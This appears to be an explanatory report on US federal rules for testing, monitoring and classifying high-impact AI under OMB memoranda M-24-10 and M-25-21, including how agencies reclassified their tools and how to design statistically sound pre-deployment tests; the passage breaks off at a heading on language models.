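# Testing, Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for High-Impact AI in US Federal Agencies

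## The rules, and the agencies and systems they bind

US federal agencies already use AI in hiring, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, is exploring new AI tools for two of the government's hiring systems, USA JOBS and USA Staffing (Robles, *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*, 2026). Whether such a tool must be tested before use depends on how much the hiring decision relies on its output. OPM thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that carries the stricter rules, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

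High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, safety or access to services. A federal agency that uses it must test it before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterward. The agency must also train the staff who operate the AI, keep people accountable for it, and give the people it affects a way to appeal and comment. Most agencies must also list the use publicly. An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the AI. The requirements apply to an AI use case, meaning a specific purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, so the same software can be subject to them in one office but not in another. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind executive agencies, issues the rules. The current version is *Accelerating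 Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21.

### From an executive order to M-25-21

The rules begin with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. It required agencies to inventory their AI use cases and to bring each application into line with the order or retire it. The same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which required OMB to give agencies guidance on AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, lists what federal law required of that guidance. The guidance had to inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, cover the naming of responsible officials, recommend ways to remove barriers to AI, identify best practices for addressing discriminatory impact on legally protected groups, and provide a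 template for agencies' plans. In 2022, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which wrote the inventory requirement into law and directed OMB to align AI contracts with its guidance. Both Acts cover independent regulatory agencies, which the 2020 order had left out.

Three years after the first Act, GAO found that OMB still had not issued the guidance. OMB issued it on 28 March 2024 as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, which also carried out an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the previous October. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and OMB then issued two new memoranda, as GAO later recounted. M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025, replaced M-24-10, and M-25-22 covers procurement. M-24-10's safeguards had taken effect on 1 December 2024, so agencies had worked under them for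 only four months when the memorandum was replaced.

Only part of this structure is required by statute. Congress required OMB to issue guidance on AI, and it required agencies to keep inventories and to publish, every two years until 2036, plans for following that guidance. No OMB director can cancel those duties. OMB itself created the high-impact category, the specific safeguards and the duty to switch off a noncompliant system, so a later director could withdraw them, just as Director Russell Vought withdrew M-24-10. The executive order also depends on the president's continued support. According to GAO's list, the only protection for the public that Congress required was guidance about discriminatory impact, and even there it asked for best practices, which are much weaker than a duty to test.

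Agencies have not always complied with requirements backed by statute either. GAO found in 2023 that ten of 23 agencies had carried out all the AI requirements specific to them. In a separate count as of July 2025, GAO identified 94 AI-related requirements in laws, orders and guidance that applied across the government or had government-wide implications.

M-25-21 is very probably still in force in December 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda included it in July 2026, and none of the later titles on the list, which run to 24 June 2026, mentions a repeal or replacement. Its inclusion is weak evidence by itself, because the list also still shows M-25-13, a funding freeze that OMB rescinded two days after issuing it. The memorandum's term "high-impact" was still in use on 30 September, when FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the inspector general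 of the Small Business Administration (SBA), its independent auditor, wanted better classification of high-impact uses. Since 29 September 2026 the administration has called AI "Super Intelligence", but the order that introduced the term left the legal definition and earlier documents unchanged, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

### The seven minimum practices

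OMB requires these safeguards for every high-impact use, unless an exemption or waiver applies:

1. Test the AI before deployment and prepare a plan to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering purpose, data, likely effects and costs.
3. Monitor the AI in use for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train operators to interpret the output and act on it.
5. Keep human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable.
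6. Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, and use it in decisions about the AI.

OMB wrote the practices to be severable, so that if a court blocked one of them the others would remain in effect.

### What changed from M-24-10

M-24-10 divided consequential AI into two categories. Safety-impacting AI could endanger people, the environment, infrastructure or strategic assets. Rights-impacting AI affected a particular person's or organization's civil rights, opportunities or access to services, and agencies had extra duties when they used it. M-25-21 merges the two categories into high-impact AI and applies one set of practices to all of it.

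| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, with extra duties for the latter | High-impact AI |
| Uses presumed to qualify | Two lists of 14 | One list of 15 |
| Testing | Results should show that benefits will appear and risks will shrink enough, or the agency should not use the AI | Testing and risk plans must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
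| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and data quality | The same subjects, plus costs and a signature accepting the risk |
| Independent review | A separate practice, covering test results too | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Three practices, with human review at least yearly | One practice, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Operator training | Yes, including the tendency to over-trust automated advice | Yes |
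| Human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Appeals | Rights-impacting AI only, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Public feedback | Agencies must consult affected communities about rights-impacting AI | Agencies must offer a way to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for disparities between groups, reduce them, or stop | No separate practice |
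| Notice of an adverse decision | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No |
| Opt-out to a human | Yes, for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | No, except in pilots when possible |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the Chief AI Officer |

The loss of notice probably matters most to individuals. Under OMB's 2024 rules, an agency had to notify people when its use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits or a finding that a transaction was fraudulent. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information about the right to appeal. Agencies also had to give reasonable and timely notice to people who interacted with an AI-based service and were likely to be affected by it. M-25-21 contains neither requirement. It still provides for appeals, and other laws may still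 require an agency to explain a denial, but the memorandum does not require the agency to disclose that AI was involved, and people who don't know this are poorly placed to challenge what the AI did.

The opt-out never applied to AI that an agency used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. A Chief AI Officer could also waive it by showing that a human alternative would be less fair or that the opt-out would impose undue hardship on the agency. Its removal therefore changed nothing for a person flagged by a fraud model, but it could take away the option of a human alternative for someone using an AI-based benefits service.

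M-25-21 weakens M-24-10's safeguards against discrimination but keeps some of them. M-24-10 recommended that agencies using rights-impacting AI check whether other data could act as a proxy for race, age or another protected trait. It required them to compare the system's performance across demographic groups in real-world conditions, and to stop using it for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 does not include this sequence of steps and instead addresses discrimination within two of its seven practices. The impact assessment must describe any data about protected classes, document potential effects on civil rights and set out planned measures against harms such as unlawful discrimination. Agencies must also monitor for adverse effects, including possible violations of civil rights law. M-25-21 keeps the general rule that an agency must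 stop using AI whose risks it cannot properly mitigate, and civil rights law still applies. But an agency can now satisfy the memo's text without calculating an error rate for each group, and could easily miss a disparity as a result.

Other changes add requirements. Human review and appeal must now also be available for AI that M-24-10 would have classified only as safety-impacting. An official must also sign to accept the risk, so that a named person is accountable for each deployment.

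The 2025 list of presumed uses differs from the 2024 list in content as well as length. It no longer includes AI that detects emotions, catches students cheating or recommends who should have custody of a child. Such a use can still be high-impact if it meets the definition, but agencies no longer presume that it does.

### Which agencies and which systems

The rules apply to nearly the whole executive branch, including the military departments, government corporations and independent regulators. OMB's definition of an agency excludes GAO, the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, including some defense laboratories. The definition also doesn't cover Congress, the courts or the states because they are not part of the federal executive branch.

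M-25-21 applies only to agencies' own use of AI, including AI that others develop, buy or run on their behalf. It places no duties on private companies, creates no rights for the public, and does not govern how agencies regulate other people's AI. In OMB's enforcement example, the rules apply when an agency uses an AI tool to assess another target, but not when the agency is evaluating whether the tool itself breaks the law.

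The requirements exclude basic and applied research unless its purpose is to develop a particular AI application for agency use. They also exclude any program that follows only rules written by people, such as one that calculates a payment with a fixed formula. They do cover very simple statistical models that learned from data, because OMB holds that no system is too simple to qualify. Where AI is one component of a larger computer system, the requirements apply only to the AI function, and other policies cover the rest of the system.

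M-25-21 does not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system, a legal category that broadly covers systems for intelligence, weapons and military command. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven minimum practices and the inventory for all their systems, though OMB encourages them to adopt the practices. The Defense Department need not inventory individual use cases, but it must still apply the practices to high-impact AI outside national security systems. M-24-10 had required yearly public totals for uses left out of the inventory, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they complied. M-25-21 has no equivalent clause, so outsiders have neither a list nor a count of the department's high-impact systems.

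### Who answers for a system

Each agency had 60 days from April 2025 to retain or designate a Chief AI Officer, the senior official who oversees classification and keeps a central record of high-impact uses. In the 24 large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers, the post must be at senior executive level or equivalent. Other agencies can appoint someone at grade 14 of the federal pay scale, one grade lower than M-24-10 allowed. The officer may also hold another job, such as Chief Information Officer. OMB expects the officer both to promote AI across the agency and to make sure the agency manages the risks, aims that will sometimes conflict.

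The same 24 agencies had 90 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the board, the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair, and the members must include people responsible for areas such as cybersecurity, budget, legal advice, privacy and civil rights. An existing body can serve as the board. The deadline was in early July 2025. According to FedScoop, the SBA's inspector general was still telling the agency in September 2026 that it needed a board.

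An independent reviewer, who works for the agency but did not help develop the AI, reads each AI system's impact assessment and identifies concerns or gaps. After receiving the reviewer's comments, a second official signs to accept the risk. M-25-21 gives the reviewer no veto. Under M-24-10, the review had the stricter purpose of ensuring that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its potential risks.

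OMB wants the power to accept risk held at the lowest appropriate level, preferably by an official accountable for the results of the program that will use the AI. There is a case for this, since that official knows the work and will have to deal with the failures. But the same official may also be the one who most wants the system running.

By contrast, the Chief AI Officer cannot delegate waivers. The officer may excuse a use from one or more practices only after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary as far as law and policy allow. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers in their published use cases, and that the Energy Department was one of the only agencies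 with one in use, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, in which case the review was not mandatory and no waiver was needed.

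## Deciding whether a use of AI is high-impact

How an agency classifies a use determines whether the seven minimum practices apply and what the public can read about it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer the inventory's questions about testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training and appeals only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. An agency that wrongly classifies a use as not high-impact therefore avoids the safeguards and gives outsiders little information that could reveal the mistake.

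### The procedure

OMB leaves each Chief AI Officer to set up the agency's process, and M-25-21 does not number the steps. In working order, they are:

1. Describe the AI's specific output, such as a score, a match, a summary or a command to a machine.
2. Identify the decision or action that the output feeds, and ask whether the output is a principal basis for it.
3. Check whether the decision has a legal, material, binding or significant effect of one of the six kinds in the definition.
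4. Check whether the use falls in one of the 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact.
5. If it does, but the agency thinks the use fails to meet the definition, write down why.
6. Send that document to the Chief AI Officer, and publish a summary of the determination with its justification.

The six kinds of effect in step 3 are effects on:

- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
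- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

The categories in step 4 are more concrete, though not exhaustive.

| Area | Uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact |
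|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, government facilities, emergency services, fire systems, food safety and traffic control |
| Machines | Movement of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people |
| Force | Attack or active defense that could cause significant injury |
| Hazardous materials | Transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents |
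| Engineering | Design, construction or testing of things whose failure would endanger people |
| Healthcare | Medical functions of devices; diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment; allocation of care in public insurance; health-insurance costs and underwriting |
| Government buildings | Access and security |
| Trade | Sanctions and controls on exports, investment and shipping |
| Speech | Blocking, removing, hiding or limiting the reach of protected speech |
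| Law enforcement | Risk scores for individuals, identifying suspects, forecasting crime, biometric identification, tracking people or private vehicles, social media monitoring, digital forensics, sentencing, bail and parole |
| Immigration | Risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking access to the US |
| Public spaces | Biometric searches that compare one person with many |
| Benefits and services | Applications, eligibility, loans, public housing, account access, fraud detection and penalties |
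| Federal employment | Screening, hiring, pay, promotion, performance, discipline, dismissal and reassignment |
| Translation | Legally binding responses, or interactions that directly inform an agency decision |

M-25-21 makes it easier for an agency to take a use out of a presumed category. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could do this, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system in its context. The officer had to report the determination to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can make the determination and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The officer doesn't have to approve it first, but can overrule it at any time and classify the use as high-impact. Under the memorandum's text, officers must give these determinations to OMB on request, but its table of deadlines lists annual reporting.

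Under the current rules, only the Chief AI Officer can excuse a high-impact tool from any of the seven practices, but a less senior official can remove the tool from the high-impact category, which exempts it from all seven.

### What counts as a principal basis

Neither memorandum defines "principal basis". The output has to be *a* principal basis for the decision, not *the* principal basis, which suggests that a use of AI can qualify even if the decision also rests on other evidence. OMB leaves agencies to judge how much weight is enough.

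OMB's M-25-21 says in its main text that a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But it adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without being high-impact, because its output may not be a principal basis for the decision.

These statements are compatible because oversight is different from reliance. A clerk who approves every recommendation is overseeing the software, but the recommendation still determines the outcome of each case. An investigator who uses AI to find a document and then reads it relies mostly on the document. In practice, though, an agency can confuse oversight with reliance and conclude that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision because a person made the final choice, without showing how often that person disagrees with the AI.

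ELITE, a Palantir tool used by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is a borderline case. It uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS determined that ELITE was not high-impact because it outputs only addresses in a standard format, which do not serve as a principal basis for significant decisions. That is reasonable if officers confirm each address by other means before they act, but if they don't, the output determines whose home they visit. It is unclear from the reason FedScoop quoted whether officers confirm the addresses.

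OMB also weakened the presumption. M-24-10 presumed that a use in a listed category was rights- or safety-impacting if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. M-25-21 applies the presumption to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. This is partly circular, because the agency has to decide whether the AI meets that test, which is the hardest question, before the presumption applies. An official who thinks the output is not a principal basis could even argue that there is no presumption to rebut and nothing to document. M-25-21 is probably better read as still requiring documentation, because the procedure calls for it whenever a use in these categories does not meet the definition of high-impact.

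OMB's inventory instructions still use the older phrase. Agencies can leave out most research AI, but they must list any that they currently use to control or significantly influence a decision about individuals. M-25-21 states that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, but does not require the seven practices for AI below the threshold.

### Three tools put through the test

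Suppose that a federal agency makes home-repair loans and has three AI tools.

The first tool reads each loan application and recommends approval or denial. A clerk confirms the recommendation, usually in under a minute. The tool's output is used in the loan decision, which affects access to credit and housing, and OMB's list explicitly includes loans. The tool is therefore high-impact, even though a clerk confirms each recommendation.

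The second tool predicts which office laptops will fail, so that the agency can order replacements. It is not high-impact, even if its output is the only basis for the order, because buying a laptop has none of the six kinds of effect and does not fall in any listed category.

The third ranks applications by their likelihood of fraud. The agency receives 1,000 a week and has enough staff to investigate 50, so they open the 50 with the highest scores. An investigator reads each of those files in full and decides whether there was fraud. Payment waits for six weeks in the meantime. Fraud detection is on OMB's list, but reasonable reviewers could disagree about the principal basis:

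- One reviewer would say that the important decision is the finding of fraud. The investigator makes that finding from the file, and the score only determines which files come first.
- Another would say that opening an investigation is itself an action. The score is almost the only basis for it, and a six-week delay is material to someone with a leaking roof.

The second view is more convincing on these facts because the ranking determines who is investigated. If the staff read all 1,000 files and the ranking changed the wait by only a day, the first view would be stronger. The agency could narrow the disagreement by checking how long applicants wait, whether investigators see the score, and how often they clear a high-scoring file. M-25-21 does not require a determination to include any of this evidence.

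Real agencies also disagree about such tools. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) found that agencies had classified almost half of the triage tools in the inventory as high-impact. For the others, a person still makes each final decision, but the tool influences which cases get a quick answer and which get close scrutiny. PATTERN, a risk-scoring tool for federal prisoners, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory with opposite classifications.

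Hiring raises the same problem. OPM doubts that tools for evaluating applicants are high-impact, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, classified a résumé-scoring tool as high-impact.

### The exemption for pilots

A high-impact use does not have to meet the minimum practices while it is a pilot. OMB sets four conditions:

1. The program is of limited scale and duration.
2. The Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go forward, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
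3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

A good reason to make pilots easy to run is that some faults appear only when real staff use a tool on real cases, and a small trial exposes fewer people to those faults than a full launch. M-24-10 encouraged pilots for the final stages of testing, but with strong monitoring and safeguards.

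The conditions are loose. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, and the phrases "when possible" and "where practicable" leave the agency a lot of discretion. Outsiders also cannot easily check the fourth condition, because the inventory's questions about safeguards are mandatory only for deployed uses.

ICE's license-plate tool tracks private vehicles over time, a use on OMB's list, and DHS had recorded it as operational since September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported in July that ICE had moved the tool back to pilot status without explanation. ICE also deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". The tool may meet the four conditions, but ICE should have explained why it counted as a limited trial after about ten months in operation.

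### How agencies reclassified their tools

The best evidence on classification comes from comparing the same tools under both memoranda. Das and colleagues linked 1,332 entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories. They first matched titles, then scored the remaining entries for similarity, and one author reviewed the likely pairs. This method may miss tools that agencies substantially renamed.

| Classification in 2024 | Linked uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but not high-impact | Not high-impact | Blank |
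|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting only | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety-impacting only | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Total rights- or safety-impacting | 272 | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

Of the 272 uses that agencies had classified as rights- or safety-impacting, they reclassified 228 (84%) as high-impact. The other 44 are no longer in the group that must have safeguards. Agencies labeled 16 of these "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which calls for a written justification in the inventory. They labeled the other 28 "not high-impact", which does not call for a justification. Of those 28 entries, 18 gave no reason, including all those from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

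A reclassification is not necessarily a mistake. OMB removed some uses from its list and narrowed the presumption in 2025, and an agency may have been too cautious in 2024. But the rule changes are unlikely to explain every reclassification. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) concluded that the two memoranda cover largely the same AI, and both memoranda use the phrase "principal basis".

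Some individual cases are also hard to explain. The Justice Department described the outputs of LexisNexis Accurint identically in both years, but moved Accurint from rights-impacting to the middle category. Veterans Affairs classified two Vivid ultrasound products as rights- and safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it reported the same output for both but classified only one as high-impact, and it didn't explain the difference in either entry.

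The middle category contained 110 entries in 2025, and most were not documented downgrades. Sixteen, shown in the table, had been classified as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, and 44 had been classified as neither. One had a blank or unusual classification that year, and the researchers could not link the remaining 49 to a 2024 entry. The new label may improve transparency for the 44, since agencies have now acknowledged that these tools belong to a sensitive category.

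The justifications are weaker. Agencies gave one for 109 of the 110 entries, but Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts. All 32 Justice Department entries used the same sentence, which restated the definition of high-impact AI and said the output did not meet it. OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, but repeating the definition does not show that the 32 tools are alike or that anyone examined them separately.

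Other agencies gave more specific reasons, of varying quality. DHS wrote that one tool's results could serve only as investigative leads and could not determine an enforcement action. This identifies a limit on the tool's use, but not how analysts weigh a match. Customs and Border Protection, another part of DHS, noted that facial matching at airline check-in was optional for travelers. In several entries, the Energy Department wrote that the tool was in development and its impact was still undetermined. That is a poor reason to exclude a tool from the high-impact category, because OMB's presumption covers expected uses as well as current ones.

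Agencies kept changing classifications after publishing their 2025 inventories. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that in April 2026, the month of the deadline for the minimum practices, the Energy Department moved two tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact. The tools, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, had been the department's only deployed high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified a records management system as not high-impact.

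The Copilot change was probably right if the laboratory's staff use the tools for ordinary office work. OMB's inventory instructions list drafting documents, summarizing reports and using AI in word processors among the common tasks that agencies can report collectively. The change might not be right if staff used Copilot to summarize the evidence in a disciplinary case. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment, so it is unclear whether the change corrected an error or avoided a deadline.

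In July, DHS moved a Customs and Border Protection tool for travelers' mobile identification down into the middle category without giving a reason, and erased the answers about safeguards that it had already supplied. It justified downgrading a visa database by saying that the tool was an advanced search function. DHS also moved a Transportation Security Administration screening tool up to high-impact, which shows that reviews can also add safeguards.

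### Is the threshold too narrow?

Many agencies cited "principal basis" when they put a tool in the middle category. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analyzed the 2025 inventory, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, told FedScoop that "principal basis" could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI with serious effects usually informs a person instead of acting alone, which makes it hard to tell whether its output is a principal basis. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

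OMB used the phrase "principal basis" in M-24-10, before the Trump administration adopted it. The AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House paper, had covered systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people, and OMB chose "principal basis" as a narrower standard. Friedler helped write the White House paper and contributed to M-24-10.

There is a serious case for a narrow test. Some commenters on OMB's draft of M-24-10 objected that its definitions could include "innocuous use cases". OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) says that OMB adjusted the definitions and lists in response. Friedler's test is easier to apply, but it could cover software that sorts incoming claims by form number or finds the regulation an official wants to cite. Each tool would need testing, an impact assessment, an independent reviewer and a signature.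 Staff doing that work would have less time for tools that can deny someone a benefit or misidentify a suspect. M-25-21 accordingly reminds agencies to keep risk management proportionate to the anticipated risk.

Commenters suggested that OMB address this problem by creating several levels of risk with different duties, as the European Union did in its AI Act, but OMB preferred what it considered a more streamlined approach. Under M-25-21, a borderline tool therefore gets either all seven practices or none, which gives agencies a strong incentive to argue that it falls below the threshold. OMB also rejected an exhaustive list of covered uses, because a tool's risk depends heavily on its context.

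However, an agency could keep its requirements proportionate without excluding a ranking tool. It could classify the tool as high-impact but keep the testing and impact assessment short if the likely harm is small. This would take more work than excluding the tool, but the agency would have evidence of how well the ranking works, and people affected by it could seek human review.

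## Testing a system before it is used

OMB's memo M-25-21 sets out the testing requirement for high-impact AI in only two sentences. Agencies must test the AI and plan how to reduce its risks, basing both on the results they expect in real use, and must identify the benefits they expect. An agency that cannot see the source code, the model or the data must test in another way, such as querying the AI service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results.

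OMB does not say what a risk mitigation plan should contain. A useful plan would name someone to deal with each weakness found in testing. For example, if a fraud model often flags applications with handwritten attachments, the agency could have a clerk read those applications before anyone delays a payment.

M-25-21 also sets no pass mark, sample size or metric. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate.

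### The missing pass mark

A single pass mark for the whole government would make little sense. Catching 90% of cases could be enough for a tool that picks files for a fraud check but far too low for one that decides which emergency calls need an ambulance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, wrote in a draft on AI evaluation that it did not believe a single meaningful metric or method was possible, partly because AI is used in so many ways and settings. NIST officials told auditors for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet.

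OMB could have required each agency to choose its own metric, sample size and minimum score and write them down before testing. Under the current text, an agency can run a small test, look at the result and then decide that it is good enough. Requiring these choices in advance would work for any kind of AI and make it much harder to approve a weak tool. M-24-10 did not require agencies to do this either.

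### Designing the test

The fraud-ranking tool for home-repair loans, described earlier, shows what a sound test involves. Suppose that 2% of the 1,000 weekly applications are fraudulent, and that the tool, which flags 50 for investigation, performs like this in an average week:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 948 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

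Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the tool flags, here 32 of 980, or 3.3%. Even with high sensitivity and a low false positive rate, 64% of the people under investigation are honest, because honest applicants greatly outnumber fraudulent ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor metric for this tool. The tool classifies 966 of the 1,000 applications correctly, an accuracy of 96.6%. A tool that flagged no applications would classify 980 correctly but catch no fraud.

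The test design should start from the decision and the harm done by each kind of error. Suppose that opening 100 files a week instead of 50 would catch 19 frauds instead of 18, but delay 81 honest applicants instead of 32. Whether catching one more fraud justifies making 49 more honest applicants wait six weeks for a repair can't be settled statistically, so the program's managers have to decide. They should do so before seeing any results, so that they don't know which answer would let the tool pass.

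The test cases should come from the agency's own applicants, because a tool can work well for one population and badly for another. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an AI model to assess structural damage from aerial images after disasters. Its officials told GAO that the model had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling, and that they expected accuracy problems in regions that differed from those in the training images. A test on images from the training regions would probably have missed the regional problems.

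Someone also has to establish the right answer for each case, which is often the hardest part. If the agency treats its investigators' past findings as the truth, a tool that copies their mistakes will do well on the test. Past findings also cover only the applications that somebody chose to investigate. A fairer test would have investigators examine a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores.

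Then the agency should compare the tool with its existing process. M-25-21 calls for this comparison in the impact assessment, and the test is a good time to collect the data. The agency can run the tool in the background for several weeks while staff choose 50 files in their usual way. If the staff catch 12 of the 20 frauds each week and the tool catches 18, the tool finds six more and delays six fewer honest people. If the staff already catch 17, the benefit is one extra fraud a week, which may not cover the cost of the software.

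The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compared SoKAT with existing solutions. The tool searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking so that crisis staff could respond. GAO reports that VA retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on those solutions enough to justify the extra cost.

### How many cases are enough

A test on a sample gives only an estimate of how the tool will perform. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty: if the agency repeated the test many times on new samples, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true figure. For a sensitivity near 90%, the number of true cases needed to get within three percentage points is:

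n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 385

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, the 0.9 and 0.1 are the expected shares of cases caught and missed, and the 0.03 is the margin of error. Only fraudulent applications count toward the 385, because honest ones can't be used to measure how much fraud the tool catches. If 2% of applications are fraudulent, the agency needs 385 ÷ 0.02, or about 19,000 records, which is more than four months of applications.

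Results from small tests can be very misleading. A sample of 200 records would contain about four frauds. If the tool caught all four, the agency could report a sensitivity of 100%, but the true figure could be as low as 40%. M-25-21 does not prohibit an agency from relying on that result. An agency can reduce this risk by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above its pass mark, which also gives it a reason to collect enough cases.

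The problem is worse for subgroups. Suppose a tenth of applicants live in rural areas, with the same 2% rate of fraud. The sample of 19,000 then includes about 1,900 rural applications, of which only 38 are fraudulent. If the tool catches 34 of the 38, its measured sensitivity is 89%, but the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 96%, so the tool could be missing anywhere from about 4% to 24% of rural fraud. This interval uses the Wilson method, which works better than the simple formula for small samples.

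To measure rural sensitivity to within three percentage points, the agency also needs 385 rural frauds. It could get them by expanding the random sample to about 190,000 records or, with much less work, by adding about 17,000 rural records to the original sample. The program receives only 100 rural applications a week, so the second option would require several years of old files.

How much this matters depends on which error hurts people. A false alarm harms an honest rural applicant, and the sample includes more than 1,800 honest rural applications, enough to measure the 3.3% false positive rate to within about one percentage point. For a tool like SoKAT, the worst error is missing someone, so the miss rate is the most important figure as well as the least certain. Agencies should therefore report the number of cases and the interval for each group along with the score. A later section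 covers the further questions that discrimination law raises about such comparisons.

These figures also assume that the agency knows the truth about every record. Fully investigating 19,000 applications would take this agency's staff more than seven years at 50 a week. It has two cheaper options:

- It could investigate all 950 or so flagged files and a random 2,000 of the rest, which is less than a sixth of the work. But it would find only about four missed frauds in the 2,000, and with so few, the estimate of sensitivity could be anywhere from about 79% to 97%.
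- It could collect 385 frauds that it has already confirmed and see how many the tool flags. This is quick, but it probably makes the tool look better than it is, because frauds that fooled the old process are missing from the test.

Either could be reasonable for a tool with modest effects, as long as the agency states the uncertainty. Seven years of investigations would be out of proportion to the risks of a loan program this size.

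### Testing without access to the model

An agency can measure everything described so far without seeing any code, by using black-box testing. It sends the tool a set of cases through the normal interface, records each output and compares it with the right answer. It can also change one detail, such as an applicant's ZIP code or the date format, and resend the case to see whether the score changes. The main weakness of this method is that the agency learns only about the kinds of cases it sends, and may not learn why the tool gets some of them wrong.

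OMB also suggests giving evaluation data to the vendor, which is riskier. The vendor could tune the product to those cases, run them on a different version from the one it sells, or score the results generously. M-25-21 encourages agencies to make sure vendors are not training on test data, since a model can learn patterns that make it look accurate in tests but perform worse in real use.

OMB issued a stricter memorandum on buying AI the same day, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22. It requires agencies to use data they have defined when they evaluate a product independently. The data should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. Agencies may let a vendor do the testing "when most appropriate", but they must monitor the testing closely and require results detailed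 enough for someone to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

An agency can satisfy both memoranda by sending the vendor the cases without the answers, scoring the outputs itself and never using the same batch twice. When it compares several vendors, it should also keep some cases in reserve to retest the winner. If the scores are close, the winning score is usually partly due to luck, and a retest on new cases gives a more accurate figure.

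### What changes with language models

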